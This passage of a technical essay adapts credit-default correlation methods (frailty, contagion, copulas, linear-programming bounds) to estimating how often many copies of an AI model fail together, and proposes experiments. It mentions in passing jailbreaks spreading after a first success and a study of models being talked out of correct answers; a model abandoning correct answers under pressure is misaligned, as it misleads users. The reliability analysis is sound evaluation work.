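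Duffie and colleagues say their framework cannot handle contagion, and researchers have since disagreed about its role. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used a different set of observable factors and could no longer reject independence with the tests of Das and colleagues. They also tested for contagion directly, using a model in which each default can temporarily raise other firms' default rates, and found no evidence of it. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* modifies the approach of Das and colleagues and reaches the conclusion in its title.

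In contrast, *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) rejected the view that observable and hidden common factors explain all the clustering. It found strong evidence of contagion, and no significant clustering remained once contagion was included. The fitted frailty may therefore have absorbed some of the effects of contagion. In a later talk, Schwenkler said that frailty was first used in this field as a residual term for whatever correlation the observable factors fail to explain.

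Nielsen and Lando also read the explanations of defaults in the database of the rating agency Moody's, as Nielsen (2011) reports in *Essays on Correlation Modelling*, an extended version of their work. They found almost none that attributed the default to a firm outside the same corporate family. Most mentioned causes such as too much debt, falling sales or lawsuits. This is evidence against defaults directly triggering other defaults, though a short account of one firm's troubles might easily omit an indirect effect.

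### Applying the test to incident logs

A developer could run the same test on AI failures. It would predict each request's probability of failure from observable features such as the subject, system prompt, model version and server. It would then go through the request log in time order, adding up the predictions, and start a new interval and a new total each time the sum reached 8. If failures are rare and independent given the observable features, and the predictions are right, the number of failures per interval should be roughly Poisson with mean 8.

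Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 fails. Eight days would then provide 100 intervals with an expected 8 failures each. To test the result, the developer would square each count's distance from 8, divide by 8 and add up the 100 values. The total should be about 100, give or take 14. If the variance were 16, twice its expected value, the total would be around 200, which chance could hardly explain.

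The log has to include requests that did not lead to a failure, since they also move the clock forward. A public database of incidents would therefore not work. The test also needs enough failures, and the six break-ins from Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests would not fill a single interval of 8.

A high variance would show that something was missing from the predictions, but not what. A frailty, contagion, a common shock or a bad estimate of the risk of medical questions could each produce a high variance.

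A pass would also be weak evidence. Lando and Nielsen point out that the test has very little power to detect contagion that works through the observable factors. A developer might, for instance, use the number of suspicious requests in the past hour as a predictor. After a successful jailbreak, other people copy it, suspicious requests increase, the predicted risk rises and the clock speeds up. The extra failures arrive at the expected rate on the new clock, so the counts look Poisson even though the first success caused the later ones. The developer would have to check separately whether suspicious requests rise after a success.

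### Survival analysis of conversations

An October 2025 study by Li and colleagues applied survival models to 36,951 turns of conversation, tracking how long nine language models held on to a correct answer under pressure. It compares Cox models, accelerated failure time models (which stretch or shrink the time to failure) and random survival forests (which average many decision trees). None, as described in the study, includes a shared frailty.

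Because turns in the same conversation are related, the study treats each conversation as a unit when calculating the uncertainty of its Cox estimates. This makes the error margins more reliable but does not measure how strongly failures are linked. The study also puts the same 700 questions to all nine models, so each question could serve as a cluster with its own frailty. This would show whether, on some questions, any model is unusually easy to talk out of a correct answer. To learn about copies, researchers would need many conversations with one model on each question.

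The accelerated failure time models predicted survival more accurately than the Cox models, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Cox models' assumption that each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. The result does not clearly count against a frailty that multiplies the hazard in the same way, because one of the best performers was a Weibull accelerated failure time model, which does this too when its features are fixed for the whole conversation. The gap may have more to do with the features, since the Cox models used values that changed at every turn while the others used summaries of each conversation.

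The researchers also turned one of their models into a warning system that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns. On conversations it had not seen before, it raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of those that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that did not. Such risk estimates, updated at every turn, could be used to rescale time in a test of whether failures in different conversations cluster more than the observable features predict.

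## What test results can and cannot identify

Most tests of AI models record only whether each copy passed or failed. These results leave much of the joint distribution undetermined, and collecting more of them does not always help.

### One point on the copula

For two copies, we can picture the copula C as a surface above all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. If each copy succeeds with probability s, a pass-or-fail test estimates the surface's height at a single point, C(s, s), which is the probability that both succeed. The surface has the same height along its edges for every copula, and the test provides no direct information about its height anywhere else.

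Christian Genest and Johanna Nešlehová described this problem for count data in 2007. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) proves a version for language models whose answers are marked right or wrong. For n interchangeable copies, a test can determine the copula's value at n − 1 points, which correspond to the probabilities that two, three and so on up to n given copies all succeed.

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, the success rates of the control pair (two copies of Mistral Small working in parallel) fix only one point of the copula, C(0.606, 0.606) = 0.571. The two Clayton copulas fitted earlier pass through this point with Kendall's taus of 0.85 and 0.79, and a Gumbel copula for survival does so with a tau of 0.84. We cannot determine from these data which tau is right, and we can learn even less from them about the tails.

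We could find more points by recording how many attempts each copy withstands before it fails. But if attempts on the same request are independent, this is equivalent to testing more copies.

### From pairs to larger groups

The copulas compared earlier gave the same joint failure rates for pairs of models but different rates for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves that this can happen with only three models, using an example where each model fails half the time and any two both fail a quarter of the time. If the failures are independent, all three models fail together on 12.5% of questions. But the same individual and pairwise rates are possible if exactly two models fail on 75% of questions and none fail on the rest, in which case all three never fail together. They are also possible if exactly one model fails on 75% of questions and all three fail on the other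 25%.

Copies that answer independently given the request cannot produce either of these last two cases. Let q be the probability that a copy fails on a given request. If exactly two of three such copies can fail on a request, then q is strictly between 0 and 1, so any other number of failures is possible too. With the rates in the example, the variance of q across requests is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, so q = 0.5 for every request and all three copies fail together 12.5% of the time.

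The structure of copies therefore removes some of the ambiguity, but it helps less as the group grows. Let m₁ be the probability that one copy fails and m₂ the probability that two copies both fail. If copies are independent given the request, then for three or more copies

m₁(m₂/m₁)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ P(all n fail) ≤ π + (1 − π)aⁿ

where a = (m₁ − m₂)/(1 − m₁) and π = (m₂ − m₁²)/(1 − 2m₁ + m₂). The lower limit applies when q is always either 0 or m₂/m₁. The upper limit applies when q is always either 1 or a, which is a common shock with probability π.

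For the control pair, m₁ is 39.4% and m₂ is 35.8%. Three copies must therefore all fail on 33% to 36% of missions, ten copies on 17% to 36%, and a thousand copies on anywhere from practically zero to 36%. The thousand-copy range includes the earlier extrapolations of 15%, 25% and 33%.

### Two kinds of correlation

A Gaussian copula is specified by the correlation between the models' hidden scores, but test results show only which scores fell below the cut-off. The ordinary correlation between those 0/1 outcomes is lower than the correlation between the scores. If two models each fail half the time and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, they both fail with probability 1/3, so the correlation between the outcomes is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or about 0.33. If they each fail only 1% of the time, the same hidden correlation gives an outcome correlation of about 0.12.

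An analyst recovers the hidden correlation, called the tetrachoric correlation, by finding the value that reproduces the observed rate of double failures. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the correlation of the outcomes instead, which accounted for most of the apparent excess of shared failures. On the MATH-500 questions, that correlation averaged 0.53, and a one-factor Gaussian copula with that value predicted that all 67 models would be wrong together on 0.16% of questions. They were marked wrong together on 5.2%, which is 32 times the prediction. With the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, the copula predicts 2.1%, and the marked rate is about 2.5 times that.

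The same mistake would have given a 17-fold gap on the programming problems, compared with a 3.1-fold gap after the correction. The corrected figures still depend on the marking, and the project's later audit gave reason to doubt the marking for mathematics.

The damage depends on what the model has to predict. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, also use a Gaussian copula for the errors of different models, in their case on true-or-false questions. They prove that if every model is wrong with probability ε and every pair has the same hidden correlation ρ, even the best way of combining unlimited answers is wrong with probability

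Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 24%, this is 21% for ρ = 0.78 and 17% for ρ = 0.53. Using the wrong correlation therefore changes the predicted error of the combined answer by about a fifth, but it changes the predicted all-wrong rate for 67 models by a factor of 13.

This may also explain why Turkmen and colleagues find that a Gaussian copula captures the errors of real models well, while Chen finds its tail too thin. Combined answers depend mostly on questions that some models get right and others get wrong, but the all-wrong rate depends on questions that every model gets wrong.

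Published correlations for copies need the same care. The control pair's 0.85 is a correlation of outcomes, and a Gaussian copula would need a hidden correlation of about 0.97 to match it.

### When more data makes a bound less reliable

Operators often want a guarantee, such as a lower bound on reliability that is correct 95% of the time. One way is to fit a dependence model, calculate the reliability it implies and subtract a margin for sampling error. The bootstrap is a common method for setting the margin. It refits the model to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the reliability estimate varies.

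Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability that a lower bound computed from a fitted model is correct can approach zero as data accumulate. Suppose the model's implied reliability approaches R + Δ, where R is the true reliability and Δ is a positive error caused by choosing the wrong family of models. The margin subtracted to get the lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of missions, but Δ stays the same. Once the margin is much smaller than Δ, the bound is almost always above the true reliability.

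In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. A one-factor Gaussian copula with these rates implies that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. Another joint distribution has the same rates for single components and pairs, but all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. Under that distribution, exactly one component fails 40.4% of the time, all three fail 26.5% of the time, and there are never exactly two failures.

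The researchers simulated data from this second distribution, fitted the Gaussian copula to the data and calculated a 95% lower bound. They did this 200 times at each sample size. As a control, they did the same with data simulated from the Gaussian copula.

| Missions | Bound is correct, wrong model | Bound is correct, right model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
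| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

Nothing in the rates for single components and pairs could have warned the analyst, because these rates are identical in the two distributions.

Copies that answer independently given the request could not produce a case as harsh as the example. Like Chen's three models, they cannot have a distribution in which exactly one of three copies often fails but exactly two never do. With the same single and pairwise rates, all three copies would succeed together between 36.1% and 42.0% of the time. The Gaussian figure of 39.2% could be too high by at most about 3 percentage points, half as much as in the example. The bound would still fail eventually, but it would take roughly four times as many missions to become equally unreliable.

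For a thousand copies, the error could be far larger. If a developer fits a Clayton copula to pairs of copies and reports a narrow confidence interval for the all-fail rate, the interval reflects only how precisely the test measured θ, not whether the Clayton copula is the right model.

### Searching every joint distribution

The alternative from Bhardwaj and colleagues assumes no dependence model. Four copies have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, so their joint distribution consists of 16 unknown probabilities that add up to 1. Each measured rate is the sum of some of these probabilities. For example, the probability that copies 1 and 2 both succeed is the sum over the four patterns in which they do. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under such constraints, then gives the smallest and largest possible probability that all four copies succeed.

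This is the source of the 50.8% to 55.7% range given earlier for four copies of Mistral Small. That range uses the four single rates and six pairwise rates. Adding the four rates for groups of three narrowed it to between 52.7% and 53.4%, so the choice of copula can make almost no difference.

These ranges treat the measured rates as exact. To allow for sampling error, the method replaces each rate with a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true rates with probability at least 95%. The guaranteed minimum then drops to 24.6% with single and pairwise rates, and to 41.2% when the rates for groups of three are included. These minimums are low because the program uses the worst combination of values within the intervals.

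If all four copies ran on the same missions, counting how often they all succeeded is simpler and more precise. A standard 95% lower bound from that count is about 50%. The linear program is most useful when an operator has tested parts of a system together but never the whole.

A thousand copies have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of failure, far too many for the general method. If the copies are interchangeable, there are only 1,001 unknown probabilities, one for each possible number of failures from 0 to 1,000. This makes the calculation feasible, but it still gives a very wide range if we have measured only pairs of copies. A developer can avoid this problem by running all thousand copies.

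Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that such a guarantee covers only the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents used in the test, so a new version of the model needs a new test.

### Which dependence models work on new requests

A dependence model can fit one set of requests and still predict joint failures badly on another. Kasa and colleagues come closest to comparing dependence models on unseen requests. They wanted to call as few AI models as possible while keeping the probability that every called model is wrong below a target. Their method, CopRoute, ranks the available models using one set of questions, then decides how far down the ranking to go for each new question. A good ranking puts models with different weaknesses near the top.

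The tests compared how many calls rankings built from several dependence models needed to meet the target, using ten datasets and pools of 11 to 500 models. The simplest ranking repeatedly adds the model that answers the most questions missed by all the models above it. The table shows the average number of extra calls that other rankings needed.

| Source of the ranking | Extra calls, all pools | Extra calls, pools of 100 models |
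|---|---|---|
| Mixture of a few hidden question types | +0.42 | −0.65 |
| Student-t copula | +1.77 | −0.68 |
| Gaussian copula | +1.97 | −0.09 |
| Random order | +7.78 | +4.19 |

No fitted model beat simple counting overall. The mixture and the Student-t copula, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, did slightly better in pools of 100 models but worse in larger ones. Kasa and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data per model.

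This is indirect evidence about which copula is right. Each contest entry is scored on how useful its ranking is, and an entry can rank well even if its joint probabilities are wrong. None of the entries was an Archimedean copula. Copies of one model all have the same expected performance, so ranking them would be meaningless. The mixture is the most relevant entry because, for copies of one model, it reduces to a mixing distribution in which q takes only a few values.

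The contest also shows how hard the tail is to estimate. Kasa and colleagues tried adjusting their rule for when to stop calling models, using the ratio of the observed all-wrong rate to the rate expected under independence. Over 187 combinations of dataset, pool size and target, the adjustment made no difference in 104, reduced the number of calls in 21 and increased it in 62. After several models have failed, few questions remain from which to estimate the ratio, so the estimate is mostly noise. Information about joint failure still helped with ranking the models. On one set of reasoning problems, ranking by accuracy alone needed up to 27 more calls than ranking that used this information.

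### A thousand copies on one request

It is tempting to make up for a shortage of requests by running more copies on each. Suppose n copies receive the same request, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of φ across requests. The variance of the share that fail is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)φ]/n

where p is the marginal failure rate. With independent copies it would be p(1 − p)/n. For estimating p, the n copies are therefore worth n/[1 + (n − 1)φ] independent trials. If φ = 0.5, a thousand copies are worth 1,000/500.5, or about two. Even an unlimited number would be worth exactly two. At the control pair's correlation of 0.85, the limit is 1.2.

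A thousand answers provide much more information about p when a developer spreads them over more requests. With φ = 0.5, ten requests with 100 copies each are worth about 20 independent trials, while 1,000 requests with one copy each are worth 1,000. But a developer who runs only one copy per request can't learn how q varies across requests. Measuring that variation requires at least two copies per request, and estimating how often q is close to 0 or 1 requires many more.

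Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example of how linked outcomes can make a test unreliable. They describe a test that works like a series of bets on a system's success and certifies the system once the stake has grown 20-fold. If each mission has at most a 50% chance of success whatever happened before, the test wrongly certifies the system at most 5% of the time. Now suppose a single coin toss decides every mission. Each mission still has a 50% chance of success, but half the time they all succeed. The stake grows by half with each success, so eight successes take it past 20 times its starting value, and the test wrongly certifies the system half the time.

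The precision of an all-fail rate estimate depends even more directly on the number of requests. If the true rate is 0.5%, the probability of seeing no such failure in n independent requests is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 598. A developer needs about 600 requests with no all-fail events to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. If one event occurs, the developer needs about 950. Chen's multiple-choice science test had no question, out of 130, that every model got wrong, but the 95% interval still included rates of up to almost 3%.

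Testing ten copies on each of the 600 requests, instead of a thousand, would be enough if the ten never all failed on the same request, because a thousand copies can all fail only if the first ten do. This shortcut works only if requests with a high q are rare. At q = 0.8, ten copies all fail 11% of the time, although a thousand almost never would.

The requests need to be independent, so rewordings of the same request add little to the count. If the shared cause of failure is the day, the developer needs results from 600 different days.

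### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment that varies requests, copies, conditions and days could distinguish the main explanations. It might begin by sampling 1,000 unrelated requests from the service's real traffic and sending the identical text of each to 1,000 isolated copies. Any request on which all the copies failed or all succeeded would then go to another 9,000 copies.

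The next table shows four models' predictions for tasks like those given to Mistral Small. The first three models match the control pair's single and pairwise rates, and the fourth, the invented case with six types of mission, nearly matches them.

| Model | None of 1,000 fails | None of 10,000 fails | All of 1,000 fail | All of 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton copula for survival (gamma frailty) | 33% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
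| Clayton copula for failure | 45% | 43% | 15% | 11% |
| Log-normal frailty | 26% | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| Common shock on two of six mission types | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

With 1,000 requests, each share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Gamma and log-normal frailties predict similar shares of requests on which every copy fails, but clearly different shares on which no copy fails. Seeing no failures in 10,000 copies on about 27% of requests would favour a gamma frailty, and so a Clayton survival copula, while a share of around 17% would favour a log-normal frailty. Some other distribution could produce either figure, so the developer should also check the shares at 10 and 100 copies.

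The best evidence for a common shock would come from requests that the first 1,000 copies all fail. Under the log-normal frailty, about 12 of the 1,000 requests would be ones that the first 1,000 copies all fail but at least one of the next 9,000 passes. The expected number is about 18 under the gamma frailty, about 41 under the Clayton copula for failure, and zero under a common shock. If all 10,000 copies fail a request, someone should check its marking before counting it as evidence of a common shock.

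The developer should also send each request to copies with a second system prompt, to test whether the frailty multiplies the hazard. If a request defeats every copy under one prompt but not the other, the shock depends on the prompt as well as the request. The developer should alternate between the prompts throughout each day. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one version after another in a campaign that took about four hours, and say they would interleave the versions in a repeat.

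To look for causes that affect unrelated requests, the developer could send each of the 1,000 requests to ten fresh copies every day for 60 days. If only the request matters, the daily total at the control pair's rates should be about 3,938 failures, give or take 19. The variation is this small because most requests have a q close to 0 or 1. Larger swings in both directions would suggest a frailty that changes from day to day, while a single day with failures on nearly every request would suggest a common shock. A shock that occurs on one day in 100 has only a 45% chance of appearing within 60 days, so not seeing one would be weak evidence against such shocks.

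Testing for contagion needs a separate part of the experiment, because the copies so far have been isolated. The inserted-error test described earlier could be run on groups of ten copies that read one another's messages, with a wrong answer inserted for one copy in a random half of the groups. If the other nine copies in those groups failed more often than copies in the remaining groups, that would favour contagion. If the two halves failed equally often but some groups had far more failures than others, a shared frailty would be the better explanation.
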